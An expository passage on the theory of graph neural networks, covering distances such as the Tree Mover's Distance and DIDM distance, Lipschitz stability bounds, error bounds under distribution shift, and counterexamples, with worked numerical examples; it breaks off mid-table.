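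In the four-node graph with edges $a$–$b$, $a$–$c$, $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$, the first round separates the nodes by their number of neighbours, which is 3 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and $c$, and 1 for $d$. Later rounds never separate $b$ from $c$, because swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Deleting $a$–$c$ leaves a path whose nodes have 2, 2, 1 and 1 neighbours, so the algorithm can distinguish the edited graph from the original.

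A message-passing layer receives the same information as one round of colouring, so if two nodes have the same colour after $T$ rounds, every network with $T$ layers gives them the same features.

Some different graphs have identical colourings. In a hexagon, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. The same is true of two separate triangles. If all features are equal, the twelve nodes share a single colour at every step. Every message-passing network therefore gives the two graphs the same output, whatever its weights, although a chemist would distinguish one ring of six atoms from two rings of three.

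The colour of a node summarises its computation tree. The root of the tree is the node itself, its children are the node's neighbours, and their children are the neighbours' neighbours, which include the original node. For example, the tree of $d$ has one child, $a$, and three grandchildren, $b$, $c$ and $d$. A network with $T$ layers uses a tree with $T+1$ levels.

### The Tree Mover's Distance

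The colouring algorithm can tell whether two trees differ, but not by how much. Chuang and Jegelka measure the difference by matching the trees level by level. The distance between two trees with roots $r$ and $r'$ is

$$\mathrm{TD}(T,T') = \|x_r - x_{r'}\| + w\cdot\min_{\text{matchings}}\sum \mathrm{TD}(\text{subtree},\ \text{matched subtree}),$$

where the weight $w$ depends on the level. If one root has fewer children, blank trees fill the gaps. A blank tree is a single node with feature zero. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the lowest total cost of matching the trees of all their nodes, again with blank trees if the graphs differ in size.

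Take a path $p$–$q$–$r$ in which every feature is 1, and delete the edge $q$–$r$. For a one-layer network, the trees have two levels and $w = 1$. All roots have the same feature, so the distance between two trees is the difference in their number of children.

| Original graph | $p$, one neighbour | $q$, one neighbour | $r$, no neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, one neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $q$, two neighbours | 1 | 1 | 2 |
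| $r$, one neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns are the nodes after the deletion. Matching every node with itself gives a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and no other matching gives a smaller total, so the TMD is 2.

The theorem concerns the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common sum-based architecture. In the version that Chuang and Jegelka analyse, layer $t$ applies a function $\varphi_t$ to the sum of a node's own features and those of its neighbours. The readout applies $\varphi_{T+1}$ to the sum over all nodes. If $K_t$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi_t$, then

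$$|h(G) - h(G')| \le K_1K_2\cdots K_{T+1}\cdot \mathrm{TMD}(G,G'),$$

with trees of $T+1$ levels. The level weights come from Pascal's triangle. Information can cross $k$ edges in $T$ layers in $\binom{T}{k}$ ways, depending on which layers move it and which leave it in place. A feature $k$ steps from the root therefore has to count $\binom{T}{k}$ times. For two layers the counts are 1, 2 and 1, which requires weights of 2 below the root and ½ one level further down.

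In the path example, if every $\varphi_t$ returns its input unchanged, a one-layer network outputs 7 before the deletion and 5 after it. With two layers, the output falls from 17 to 9, and the TMD is 8. In both cases, the change in output equals the bound.

This product of constants is sufficient only if the layer functions map zero to zero. A layer that always returns the number $c$ has Lipschitz constant 0, but adding a node to the graph still changes the sum of its outputs by $c$.

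Which edges matter most depends on the aggregation. Chuang and Jegelka's general bound on the TMD from deleting an edge grows with the degrees of its endpoints, $d_u$ and $d_v$. For two layers and features of 1, the bound is $4 + 2(d_u + d_v)$, which is 12 if both nodes have two neighbours and 404 if both have 100. For a degree-normalised operator, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong found instead that edits at low-degree nodes do the most harm.

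The TMD does not collapse on sparse graphs, and it correlates with how much accuracy networks lose under distribution shift. However, it is slow to compute. Chuang and Jegelka report an average of 32 seconds for a pair of graphs from DD, so comparing 1,000 such graphs with one another would take about 185 days on one process. Comparing 1,000 of the smaller NCI1 graphs would take two days.

The TMD is also unbounded. A single node with feature 1 is at distance $n-1$ from a graph with $n$ such nodes and no edges, so no finite number of balls of a fixed radius can cover all graphs. The covering argument for generalisation therefore works with the TMD only if the graphs have a maximum size.

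### Distances that match message passing exactly

Böker, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this growth by replacing counts with shares of all nodes, as normalised-sum aggregation does. In the four-node graph, the first level of $a$'s description is that three quarters of all nodes are its neighbours. The second level adds that half of all nodes are neighbours with degree share ½, and a quarter are neighbours with degree share ¼. Further levels continue in the same way, and the full description is called an iterated degree measure. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* presents it as the graphon counterpart of a computation tree. The whole graph has a distribution of iterated degree measures (DIDM), with one measure per node.

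The distance between two graphs is again the cost of matching these descriptions, but a penalty for any difference in total share replaces the blank trees. In the path example, the distance at depth one is 2/9, which is the TMD divided by $n^2$. The distance between a graph and its duplicated copy is zero.

Böker and colleagues prove that normalised-sum networks are Lipschitz in this distance. Their constant satisfies

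$$C_0 = 0,\qquad C_t = \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi_t)\,(M_{t-1} + C_{t-1}),$$

where $M_{t-1}$ is the largest size of the features after layer $t-1$. Including $M_{t-1}$ takes care of layers that do not map zero to zero. If no layer magnifies differences and no feature exceeds 1, the constant for five layers and a readout is 6. The growth with depth is slow partly because the distance itself increases as it compares deeper trees.

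They also prove a converse. For every $\varepsilon$ there are a depth, a Lipschitz constant and a tolerance $\delta$ such that, if every network with at most that depth and Lipschitz constant gives outputs within $\delta$ of each other on two graphs, the graphs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The proof is by contradiction. If the claim failed, there would be pairs of graphs more than $\varepsilon$ apart on which ever larger classes of networks gave ever closer outputs. By compactness, a subsequence of these pairs would converge to two graphons, still at least $\varepsilon$ apart, on which every network gave equal outputs. This is impossible, because some network gives different outputs on any two graphons at positive distance. The argument gives no values for the depth, the constant or the tolerance.

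These results cover graphs without node features. Rauchwerger and colleagues extend both directions to graphs with features and call the resulting distance the DIDM mover's distance. Their algorithm for computing it takes on the order of $TN^5\log N$ steps for $T$ layers and $N$ nodes, because it solves a matching problem for each pair of nodes at every level.

Böker and colleagues consider their distances too slow to compute in practice and suggest comparing the outputs of many untrained networks instead. To test how much information such outputs retain, they froze the random weights of a GIN with normalised sums and trained only its output layers. On five of six data sets, this network beat the fully trained version or came within one percentage point of it. On the sixth, REDDIT-BINARY, it scored 82.3%, compared with 89.7% after full training.

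Cut distance is finer than necessary because it is positive between some graphs that no message-passing network can tell apart, such as a graph of two separate triangles and a hexagon. The first has a triangle density of 12/216, and the second has a triangle density of 0. Graphs within cut distance $\varepsilon$ of each other have triangle densities within $3\varepsilon$, so these two graphs are at least 0.018 apart.

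Böker and colleagues relate their distance to an older one, the tree distance. The tree distance can match each node with a weighted mixture of nodes, whereas cut distance rearranges the nodes. The weights form a matrix $P$ with non-negative entries, whose rows and columns each add up to 1, and the tree distance compares $AP$ with $PA'$. For the hexagon and the two triangles, setting every entry of $P$ to 1/6 makes every entry of both products 1/3, so the distance is zero.

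Convergence in the tree distance is equivalent to convergence of the densities of all trees. Convergence in cut distance also requires the densities of triangles and every other pattern to converge. Functions such as the triangle density are therefore continuous in cut distance, but no message-passing network can compute them. With the DIDM distance, by contrast, message-passing networks can approximate every continuous function on graphs with features, as Rauchwerger and colleagues prove.

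The random graphs with ten communities are a larger example. Their model has a positive cut distance from the constant graphon 0.26, but in both models every node is expected to be connected to 26% of the nodes. If all features are equal, the DIDM distance is therefore zero, and message passing gives the same output on both graphons, however large its constant is.

The DIDM distance for normalised sums does not help with sparse graphs, because it goes to zero whenever the cut distance does, and the cut distance between sparse graphs goes to zero as they grow. For example, a ring of 10,000 nodes and a 100-by-100 grid that wraps around at the edges differ by only 0.0002 at depth one, although every node has two neighbours in the ring and four in the grid.

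### Sparse graphs as operators

*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) covers sparse and dense graphs in one theory by describing a graph through its effect on node features. It uses graphops, which Ágnes Backhausz and Balázs Szegedy introduced. A graphop is a symmetric linear operator that maps non-negative functions on the nodes to non-negative functions. The node set may be finite or infinite. Adjacency matrices and graphons are both graphops.

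For instance, let the nodes be the points of a circle, and connect each point to the two points one radian away from it. The operator is

$$(Af)(x) = f(x+1) + f(x-1).$$

Each point has two neighbours, as in a long ring. A graphon cannot represent these edges because two points have zero length and an integral over them is zero.

Amran and colleagues work with bounded-fibre operators, or bofops. The fibre of a node is the measure that represents its neighbourhood, and aggregation integrates the features over that measure. An operator is a bofop if the total mass of every fibre is at most some number $r$. This mass depends on the aggregation.

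| Aggregation | Mass of a node's fibre | When one bound $r$ covers graphs of all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Number of neighbours | The maximum degree is limited |
| Normalised sum | Number of neighbours divided by $n$ | Always |
| Symmetric average, $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ | $\sum_u 1/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$ over neighbours $u$ of $v$ | Connected nodes have comparable degrees |

Molecules fit the first row with a small $r$. Ordinary mean aggregation does not fit, because its matrix is generally not symmetric.

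**Profiles and the action metric.** To compare operators on different node sets, the theory tests how they act. We choose $k$ functions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ on the nodes, with values between −1 and 1, and apply $A$ to each. We then record the joint distribution over the nodes of

$$(v_1,\dots,v_k,\ Av_1,\dots,Av_k,\ f),$$

where $f$ is the node features. The set of all distributions that we can produce in this way is the $k$-profile.

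On two triangles, for example, let $v$ be 1 on one triangle and 0 on the other. Then $Av$ is 2 on the first triangle and 0 on the second, so half the nodes have the pair (1, 2) and half have (0, 0). No function on the hexagon produces this distribution. If a node has the pair (1, 2), both its neighbours must have the value 1, so they also have the pair (1, 2). Repeating this step around the ring gives every node the pair (1, 2), so none can have (0, 0).

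The action metric between two graphs is the sum over all $k$ of $2^{-k}$ times the distance between their $k$-profiles. The distance between two profiles is the largest distance from a distribution in either profile to the nearest distribution in the other.

Profiles contain enough information to run a message-passing network. If one of the test functions is the feature $f$ itself, the recorded distribution includes both $f$ and $Af$, which are the inputs to the update function. Amran and colleagues use this to prove that

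$$\|\Phi(A,f) - \Phi(B,g)\| \le C\, d_M\big((A,f),(B,g)\big),$$

where $d_M$ is the action metric and $\Phi$ ends with an average over the nodes. The constant $C$ depends on the number of layers, the Lipschitz constants of the layer functions and $r$, but not on the number of nodes.

For a fixed $r$, the space of bofops with features is compact in the action metric. But like cut distance, this metric makes finer distinctions than needed, since it separates the hexagon from the two triangles. Amran and colleagues therefore extend the DIDM distance to neighbourhoods of mass up to $r$ and show that convergence in the action metric implies convergence in this distance. The space is also compact in the DIDM distance, and finite weighted graphs come arbitrarily close to every object in it.

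| Distance | Hexagon and two triangles | Large sparse graphs | Compact space for all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut distance | Apart | Collapse | Yes |
| Tree Mover's Distance | Zero | Stay apart | No |
| DIDM, normalised sum | Zero | Collapse | Yes |
| Action metric, sum | Apart | Stay apart | Yes, for fixed $r$ |
| DIDM, sum | Zero | Stay apart | Yes, for fixed $r$ |

With sum aggregation, the DIDM distance between the ring and the grid of 10,000 nodes is 2 at depth one, instead of 0.0002. The distance between a hexagon and a ring of 600 nodes with equal features is zero, so every sum-based network with an average readout gives them the same output. More generally, such a network transfers between sparse graphs of different sizes if they contain nearly the same mix of neighbourhood trees, though larger graphs often contain trees that smaller ones lack.

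### Limits of the sparse theory

The bound on neighbourhood mass excludes many social networks. In a star with one hub and 999 outer nodes, where every feature is 0, changing the hub's feature to 1 moves the graph by at most 0.002 in the action metric, because only one node in 1,000 is different. But after one layer of sum aggregation, every outer node changes from 0 to 1, so the average output rises by 0.999. On larger stars, the same change is even smaller in the action metric, and the average output still rises by almost 1. Amran and colleagues conjecture that message passing is not uniformly continuous on graphops in general, and the stars confirm this, since their average degree stays below 2.

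Dividing the sums by the largest degree restores the bound but brings back the original problem. If one person in a network has 5,000 friends and most have ten, the typical neighbourhood has a mass of only 0.002 after the division.

Amran and colleagues prove a weaker property than a Lipschitz inequality for the DIDM distance. For any permitted change in the output, there is a threshold such that changes to the graph smaller than the threshold keep the output within that limit. The same threshold works for all graphs and all networks in the class, but they give no formula for it. They also prove that the covering number is finite, but give no explicit bound. Their generalisation theorem therefore guarantees that the gap between training loss and expected loss vanishes as the number of training graphs grows, but does not specify how many graphs are enough, whereas Levie's formula for dense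 graphs gives a number.

The action metric also cannot be used directly on data, because the profile of even a small graph is an infinite set of distributions. Amran and colleagues describe their construction of networks on profiles as purely theoretical.

Le and Jegelka had earlier used graphops to obtain an explicit rate, for a much narrower set of graphs. They start from a single operator $A$ on the interval [0, 1] and build a version $A_n$ for $n$ nodes by averaging over $n$ equal pieces. Their bound is

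$$d_M(A, A_n) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C_AC_v}{n}} + \frac{C_v+1}{n},$$

where $C_A$ is the Lipschitz constant of the operator. The action metric here uses only test functions with Lipschitz constant at most $C_v$. For a ring-like graph with $C_A = 2$, and with $C_v = 1$, the bound is 0.091 at 1,000 nodes and 0.028 at 10,000. The two finite versions are therefore at most 0.12 apart.

The bound for a whole network is much larger. Le and Jegelka replace $C_A$ by a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of layers, and multiply the square root by another constant that depends on the architecture. Even if that constant is 1, the bound for three layers with 64 features and one-step filters falls below 1 only at about 57 million nodes. The bound also compares the sets of input–output pairs that the networks can produce on the two graphs, rather than their outputs for one input.

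Le and Jegelka's proof requires the operator to turn functions that are constant on each of the $n$ pieces into functions of the same kind, or Lipschitz functions into Lipschitz functions. They call this their most restrictive assumption and verify it for infinite paths and grids, hypercubes and Lipschitz graphons. A set of molecules doesn't repeat one pattern at every size as these examples do, so the only guarantee that covers molecules of all sizes is the one without a rate.

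## From stable outputs to a bound on error under shift

The theorems so far limit how much a network's output changes when the graph changes, but users care about the error on the new graphs. A bound on this error follows from the theorems by a short argument, which requires an assumption about the correct answers as well as one about the network.

### The inequality and its proof

Let $S$ be the distribution of the training graphs (the source) and $T$ that of the test graphs (the target). For a graph $G$, let the number $g(G)$ be the correct answer and $h(G)$ the network's output. The errors $e_S$ and $e_T$ are the averages of $|h(G)-g(G)|$ under $S$ and $T$. To compare the distributions, we pair source graphs with target graphs and average the distance $d$ between paired graphs. The Wasserstein distance $W(S,T)$ is the smallest such average over all pairings.

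Suppose that $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$ and the labelling rule $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, both with respect to $d$. For a source graph $G$ and its partner $G'$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|h(G')-g(G')| \le |h(G)-g(G)| + |h(G')-h(G)| + |g(G)-g(G')|.$$

The last two terms add up to at most $(L_h+L_g)\,d(G,G')$. Averaging over the best pairing gives

$$e_T \le e_S + L\,W(S,T),\qquad L = L_h+L_g.$$

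Nothing in the proof is specific to graphs. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, proved a bound of this kind for functions whose smoothness a kernel measures. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the kernel condition by a Lipschitz condition. If every network in the class has constant at most $K$, their bound is

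$$e_T \le e_S + 2K\,W(S,T) + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single network in the class can reach. The proof compares $h$ with that best network instead of with $g$, so $g$ itself need not be continuous. If no network in the class can follow $g$, then $\lambda$ is large.

Consider the three-layer normalised-sum network for which two proofs gave constants of 12 and 84 for changes to the graph. Suppose the answers lie between 0 and 1, $L_g$ is 1 and the training error is 0.03. The test graphs are the training graphs with every edge weight raised by 0.02, so the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, measured using cut distance, is 0.02. With the constant 12, the target error is at most 0.03 + 13 × 0.02 = 0.29. This bound is informative, since always answering ½ only guarantees an error of at most 0.5. With the constant 84, the bound for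 the same network and data is 0.03 + 85 × 0.02 = 1.73, which is vacuous because no answer can be wrong by more than 1.

Chuang and Jegelka apply the bound of Shen and colleagues to GNNs, with the Tree Mover's Distance as $d$. The bound holds for $|h-g|$, but they state it for the share of wrong classifications, for which it is false. Suppose every graph has a positive label, and the network's score is just above the threshold on all source graphs and just below it on all target graphs. The share of errors is then 0 on the source graphs and 1 on the target graphs, although $W$ can be as small as we like and another network could classify every graph correctly.

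Adding a margin fixes the bound for classification. We count a source graph as an error if its score is on the wrong side of the threshold or within $m$ of it. A target graph can then be misclassified only if the source graph paired with it counts as an error, their scores differ by at least $m$, or their labels differ. The probability that the scores differ by at least $m$ is at most $L_hW/m$, which is 0.24 when $L_h = 12$, $W = 0.02$ and $m = 1$.

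### Two graphs from two models

Two graphs can be far apart because their random models differ or only because each is a small sample. Zhu and colleagues separate these contributions. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ come from graphons $W_1$ and $W_2$. Write $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ for the operator distance between each graph and its own graphon, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gra}}$ for the operator distance between the two graphons under a suitable matching of positions. For a message-passing network $\Phi$,

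$$\|\Phi(G_1)-\Phi(G_2)\| \le L_\theta\,(1+C_{\text{PE}})\,(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_{\text{gra}}+\varepsilon_2).$$

The proof again compares the graphs through their limits, with an added step from $W_1$ to $W_2$. The network's constant, $L_\theta$, grows only linearly with depth in this proof if no layer amplifies its input. $C_{\text{PE}}$ is the constant for the node inputs and needs a separate explanation.

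If $\varepsilon_1 = 0.03$, $\varepsilon_2 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{gra}} = 0.02$, the sum is 0.06. As in the earlier bound for a perturbed graphon, larger graphs reduce only the sampling errors, so the sum never falls below 0.02.

The theorem assumes dense graphs without node features, and the sampling rate also requires exact edge weights and a Lipschitz graphon. The theorem does not involve labels, so it bounds the change in output but not the error.

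### Positional encodings and eigenvalue gaps

When nodes have no features, Zhu and colleagues give each one a positional encoding, a list of numbers that describes its place in the graph. These numbers are usually the node's entries in $k$ eigenvectors of the graph operator. A network can then ignore the edges and treat the encodings as a set, which replaces $1+C_{\text{PE}}$ in the bound with $C_{\text{PE}}$.

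For this encoding, up to a numerical factor,

$$C_{\text{PE}} = \frac{\sqrt k}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between one of the $k$ eigenvalues and the rest of the spectrum. The theorem also requires $\gamma > 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the operator.

Two eigenvectors are enough to show where $1/\gamma$ comes from. Suppose their eigenvalues are $\lambda+\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ couples them. On these two directions, the new operator is

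$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda+\gamma & \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & \lambda\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new eigenvectors are the old ones rotated through an angle $\theta$ with $\tan 2\theta = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the angle is 5.7° if the gap $\gamma$ is 0.1, 32° if it is 0.01 and 44° if it is 0.001. When $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, the angle is about $\varepsilon/\gamma$ radians, and the Davis–Kahan theorem gives a bound of the same form for any number of eigenvectors. The factor $\sqrt k$ arises because the squares of the $k$ movements add up.

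The graphon $\min(x,y)$ shows how quickly the constant grows.

| Eigenvectors $k$ | Smallest gap $\gamma$ | $\sqrt k/\gamma$ | Operator change must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.0079 | 218 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.00020 | 15,500 | 0.00010 |

Zhu and colleagues number eigenvalues from the smallest up, but this graphon has no smallest eigenvalue because its eigenvalues approach zero from above. The table therefore uses the largest eigenvalues. With the example's sampling error of 0.03, the theorem applies for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 3$.

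Eigenvectors also have no natural sign. If $v$ is a unit eigenvector, so is $-v$, and switching between them moves the encoding by 2 even though the graph is the same. The proof uses matching signs for the two graphs, but an eigensolver may return either sign. The guarantee therefore requires a network whose output doesn't depend on the signs, or a way to align them.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse an encoding that avoids part of the problem. It projects fixed node signals onto the span of the $k$ eigenvectors, which can be stable even when the individual eigenvectors are not. In the model with ten communities, nine patterns share the eigenvalue 0.06, so their eigenvectors are arbitrary and $\gamma$ is zero. However, a gap of 0.06 still separates the eigenvalues of all ten community patterns from the remaining eigenvalues. But if the signal is constant, the projection returns the same constant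 at every node, and the encoding is stable because it contains no information about the communities.

### A bound in three factors

Wan, Mu and Kaski (2026), in *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS*, bound the error itself, for graph classification. They return to the kernel setting of Redko and colleagues, who simply assumed that the smoothness norm was at most 1, and work out what this norm depends on. With high probability,

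$$e_T \le e_S + \sqrt{\Delta_D}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda_r}}\cdot(K'\,\Xi+K''),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The three factors are the domain discrepancy, the spectral geometry and the amplitude.

As in the analysis of Maskey and colleagues, each class has its own random model with hidden node positions. The discrepancy $\Delta_D$ equals $2C^2L'$ times the largest Wasserstein distance, over the classes, between the source and target distributions of positions, where $L'$ is a regularity constant. The penalty scales with the square root of $\Delta_D$, so making the shift in positions a hundred times smaller reduces it only tenfold. The theory also allows the function that turns positions into edge weights to change, but $\Delta_D$ depends only on the shift in positions, so it is zero if only that function changes.

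For the spectral factor, we write the loss as a sum $\sum_i c_i\psi_i$ of patterns over the space of graphs, where the kernel assigns each pattern an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The squared smoothness norm is $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i$, so patterns with smaller eigenvalues add more to it for the same coefficient. If the loss contains only the first $r$ patterns, the squared norm is at most $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_r$. A richer class of losses needs a larger $r$, which lowers $\lambda_r$ and raises the penalty.

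The amplitude bounds the largest disagreement between the network and the labelling rule. $\Xi$ includes the effects of imperfect training, a limited network class and label noise. It also includes the difference between the network on a finite graph and its limit, and this difference shrinks as graphs grow. $K'$ and $K''$ depend on the final classifier.

The assumptions are demanding. The labelling rule must be the same in both domains and belong to the class of networks under study. The loss must lie exactly in the span of the first $r$ patterns, and a bounded change to the trained network's weights and random model must bring that network close to the best one in the class. Aggregation must use the mean, edge weights must be exact, and node features must be the same function of position in both domains.

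Wan and colleagues warn that, without further conditions, the bound should be read as "a set of *qualitative predictions*" rather than a tight estimate of error. For example, error should grow with the shift in positions, and larger graphs should reduce the penalty. The experiments look for such trends.

A calculation supports the warning. The amplitude limits the disagreement on every graph, so it bounds the target error directly, up to a factor $\sqrt C$. The shift penalty improves on this bound only if $\Delta_D < \lambda_r$. With two classes, $L' = 1$ and $\lambda_r = 0.01$, this requires the positions to shift by no more than 0.00125.

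### Labels that jump

The first inequality requires a labelling rule with a moderate Lipschitz constant, and the rules for some simple graph properties don't have one. For example, if the label is 1 for connected graphs and 0 for others, deleting the only edge between two complete graphs of 500 nodes each changes the label from 1 to 0 but moves the whole graph by only 0.000002 in cut distance. The labelling rule's constant is therefore at least 500,000, and for graphs with $n$ nodes it is at least $n^2/2$. A network with constant 84 can change its output by at most 0.00017 when the edge is deleted, so its errors before and after the deletion add up to more than 0.999.

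Choosing another distance does not remove the difficulty. If $d$ counts edited edges, connectivity has constant 1, but two 1,000-node graphs whose edges are set by independent coin tosses are about 250,000 apart, so $W$ is very large. Under the tree distance, a hexagon and two separate triangles are at distance zero, yet only the hexagon is connected, so no constant is large enough.

The requirement is stricter than necessary, because the proof compares labels only within the pairs. For labels of 0 and 1, we can replace $L_gW$ by the share of pairs whose labels differ. If 2% of pairs differ, this term adds 0.02 to the bound, however abruptly the label jumps. Coin-toss graphs with 1,000 nodes are almost always connected, so connectivity causes no trouble on them. On real data, estimating the share of pairs that differ still requires some knowledge of the target labels.

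### What a small constant costs

A network with a constant output has $L_h = 0$, but its source error is ½ if the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. If two training graphs with labels 0 and 1 are at distance $D$, a network that gets both right must have $L_h \ge 1/D$, and $L_g$ is at least $1/D$ as well. The penalty is then at least $2W/D$, which is below ½ only if the shift $W$ is less than $D/4$. The ten-community model and the model without communities are 0.015 apart in cut distance, so for a network that separates them, the bound is lower than the ½ error of guessing only if the shift is below 0.004.

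Positional encodings involve the same trade-off. Using more eigenvectors lets the network distinguish more graphs but also makes $C_{\text{PE}}$ larger. Zhu and colleagues found in their experiments that an intermediate number works best.

### Output change is not error

When only the labelling rule changes, for example because a bank redefines fraud, the error can rise sharply even if every term in Zhu and colleagues' decomposition is close to zero. A change in output may also be harmless, for example if the score of a correctly classified graph rises from 5 to 9. It may even be necessary, if the correct answer has changed by the same amount.

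The bound can include a changed labelling rule through the term $\lambda$. If the graphs keep their distribution but 30% of the labels flip, $W$ is zero and $\lambda$ is at least 0.3, because no single network can match both sets of labels. Alternatively, we can measure the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so that flipped labels count as part of the shift. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) proves the inequality in this form.

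Both versions are correct, but neither helps someone who has only unlabelled test graphs. Chuang and Jegelka point out that $W$ can be estimated without target labels, but they have to assume that $\lambda$ is small, because the same unlabelled graphs are compatible with both the old definition of fraud and the new one.

### Worst-case and measured constants

In their perturbation experiment, Chuang and Jegelka replace the worst-case constant in their theorem with the largest ratio of output change to distance in a sample of graph pairs. This ratio can fit the data well, but it is only a lower bound on the true constant, so it guarantees nothing about pairs outside the sample.

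Zhu and colleagues estimate constants of about 4.4 and 20 for two pretrained graph models, AnyGraph and GFT, by trying 30 random directions around each input. They take the small variation between inputs as a sign that the estimates are tight. But the variation would also be small if the random directions missed the most sensitive direction equally at every input, which can happen. If the input has 10,000 dimensions and the output depends on only one direction, the largest slope among 30 random directions is typically about 2% of the true slope.

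If we have the target graphs, we don't need the network's Lipschitz constant. The middle term of the proof, $|h(G')-h(G)|$, requires no labels, so we can run the network on both graphs of every pair and average the differences. This average replaces $L_hW$ and is never larger for the same pairing. The label term remains unknown. We still need a Lipschitz constant to predict the effect of a shift before we have any target graphs.

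### Graphs whose operators cannot be compared

Some pairs of graphs have no useful matching between their nodes. For example, two electricity distribution networks may differ in their number of buses (connection points), their layout and the electrical properties of their lines. Wu, Campbell and Scaglione (2026), in *Graph Transfer Learning via Shared Latent Geometry*, argue that bounds based on operator distance are vacuous in such cases, and instead compare the codes that a trained neural network computes from the graphs.

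During training, a teacher encoder receives the full state of a simulated network, such as the voltage at every bus. A student encoder receives only the measurements from some of the buses, plus eigenvector entries that describe their positions. The method trains the two encoders to produce similar codes, and a shared decoder turns either code into a prediction for any number of nodes. After training, only the student and the decoder are used.

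For a new network, the bound of Wu and colleagues is

$$\text{error} \le \varepsilon_\star + K(\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_x).$$

$\varepsilon_\star$ is the decoder's error on the teacher's training codes, $\varepsilon_c$ is the Wasserstein distance between the teacher's and the student's codes on the training networks, and $\varepsilon_x$ is the distance between the student's codes on the new network and its codes on the training networks. $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the code. This bound has the same form as the first inequality, with codes in place of graphs. Estimating $\varepsilon_x$ requires no labels.

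They also prove a partial converse. If moving the codes away from the teacher's always raises the error by at least a certain amount, then good transfer implies that the codes are close to the teacher's. Without that condition, a decoder might give equally good answers for very different codes.

The theorem again relies on the labelling rule, since it assumes that the correct answer for the new network is a Lipschitz function of the code and that the decoder already approximates this function. Wu and colleagues describe the second condition as verifiable during training, but it depends on the correct answers for a network that nobody has seen yet. The condition holds if codes map to correct answers in the new network as they did in the old ones. A change in that mapping cannot be detected from the student's codes alone.

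On synthetic graphs from the training model, the bound is 0.0171 + 1.10 × (0.0085 + 0.0051) = 0.032, and the measured error is 0.0144. (This version replaces $\varepsilon_c$ by the movement of the teacher's codes on the test graphs.) The bound holds, but this provides little evidence about whether distance between codes predicts error. $K = 1.10$ is the 95th percentile of the values that the same 150 test graphs required, so about 95% of them satisfy the bound by construction. The average error is also below 0.0171 in all three test families, so on average the bound would hold even with $K = 0$. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that $K$ is hard to estimate and can make the bound "loose or vacuous".

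The distances may be more useful for choosing additional training data. Wu and colleagues found that 7,501 of 10,000 candidate power networks had teacher codes far from the training codes. They trained further on 2,000 of these, with an added penalty on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and $\varepsilon_\star$ fell from 0.209 to 0.112. Further training on 2,000 randomly chosen networks might have lowered it too.

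## Counterexamples to continuity and to transfer

The bound on error under shift requires that, for some distance between graphs, the network is continuous, the test graphs are close to the training graphs, and graphs that are close have similar correct answers. Each counterexample below breaks one of these conditions.

### One molecule at two resolutions

A chemist can draw ethane as a graph with eight nodes, one per atom, or with two nodes that each stand for a carbon atom and its three hydrogens. Both graphs describe the same molecule, but *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (Koke, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that common GNNs can give them very different outputs.

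Their notion of closeness comes from heat flow. If the node features $x$ are temperatures and heat flows faster along heavier edges, the temperatures after time $t$ are $e^{-tL}x$, where $L$ is the Laplacian. The matrix $e^{-tL}$ is called the heat kernel. When the edges inside a cluster of nodes are very heavy, the temperatures in the cluster equalise almost at once, so the cluster behaves like a single node. Let $L_\omega$ be the Laplacian after we multiply all weights inside the clusters by $\omega$, and let $\underline L$ be the Laplacian of the coarse graph, which has one node per cluster. Then, for every $t > 0$,

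$$\|e^{-tL_\omega} - J^\uparrow e^{-t\underline L}J^\downarrow\| \to 0 \quad\text{as } \omega\to\infty.$$

Here $J^\downarrow$ averages the features over each cluster, and $J^\uparrow$ copies each cluster's value back to its members. Each node has a mass, and a merged node's mass is the sum of its members' masses. The Laplacian divides each node's row by that node's mass.

The problem appears in a triangle where a heavy edge of weight $\omega$ joins nodes 1 and 2, and edges of weight 1 join both to node 3. The Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 3 and $2\omega+1$, and the last has eigenvector (1, −1, 0), the contrast between nodes 1 and 2. Merging these two nodes gives a node of mass 2, joined to node 3 by an edge of weight 2. The Laplacian of this coarse graph has eigenvalues 0 and 3, so the heat kernels of the two graphs differ only in that contrast, by exactly $e^{-(2\omega+1)t}$.

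A graph convolutional network (GCN) adds a self-loop of weight 1 to every node and then divides each entry $A_{uv}$ by $\sqrt{d_ud_v}$. The entry between nodes 1 and 3 becomes $1/\sqrt{3(\omega+2)}$, which tends to zero as $\omega$ grows. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 have feature 1 and node 3 has feature 0.

| Graph | Heat-kernel distance from the coarse graph at $t = 0.1$ | GCN layer's output at node 3 |
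|---|---|---|
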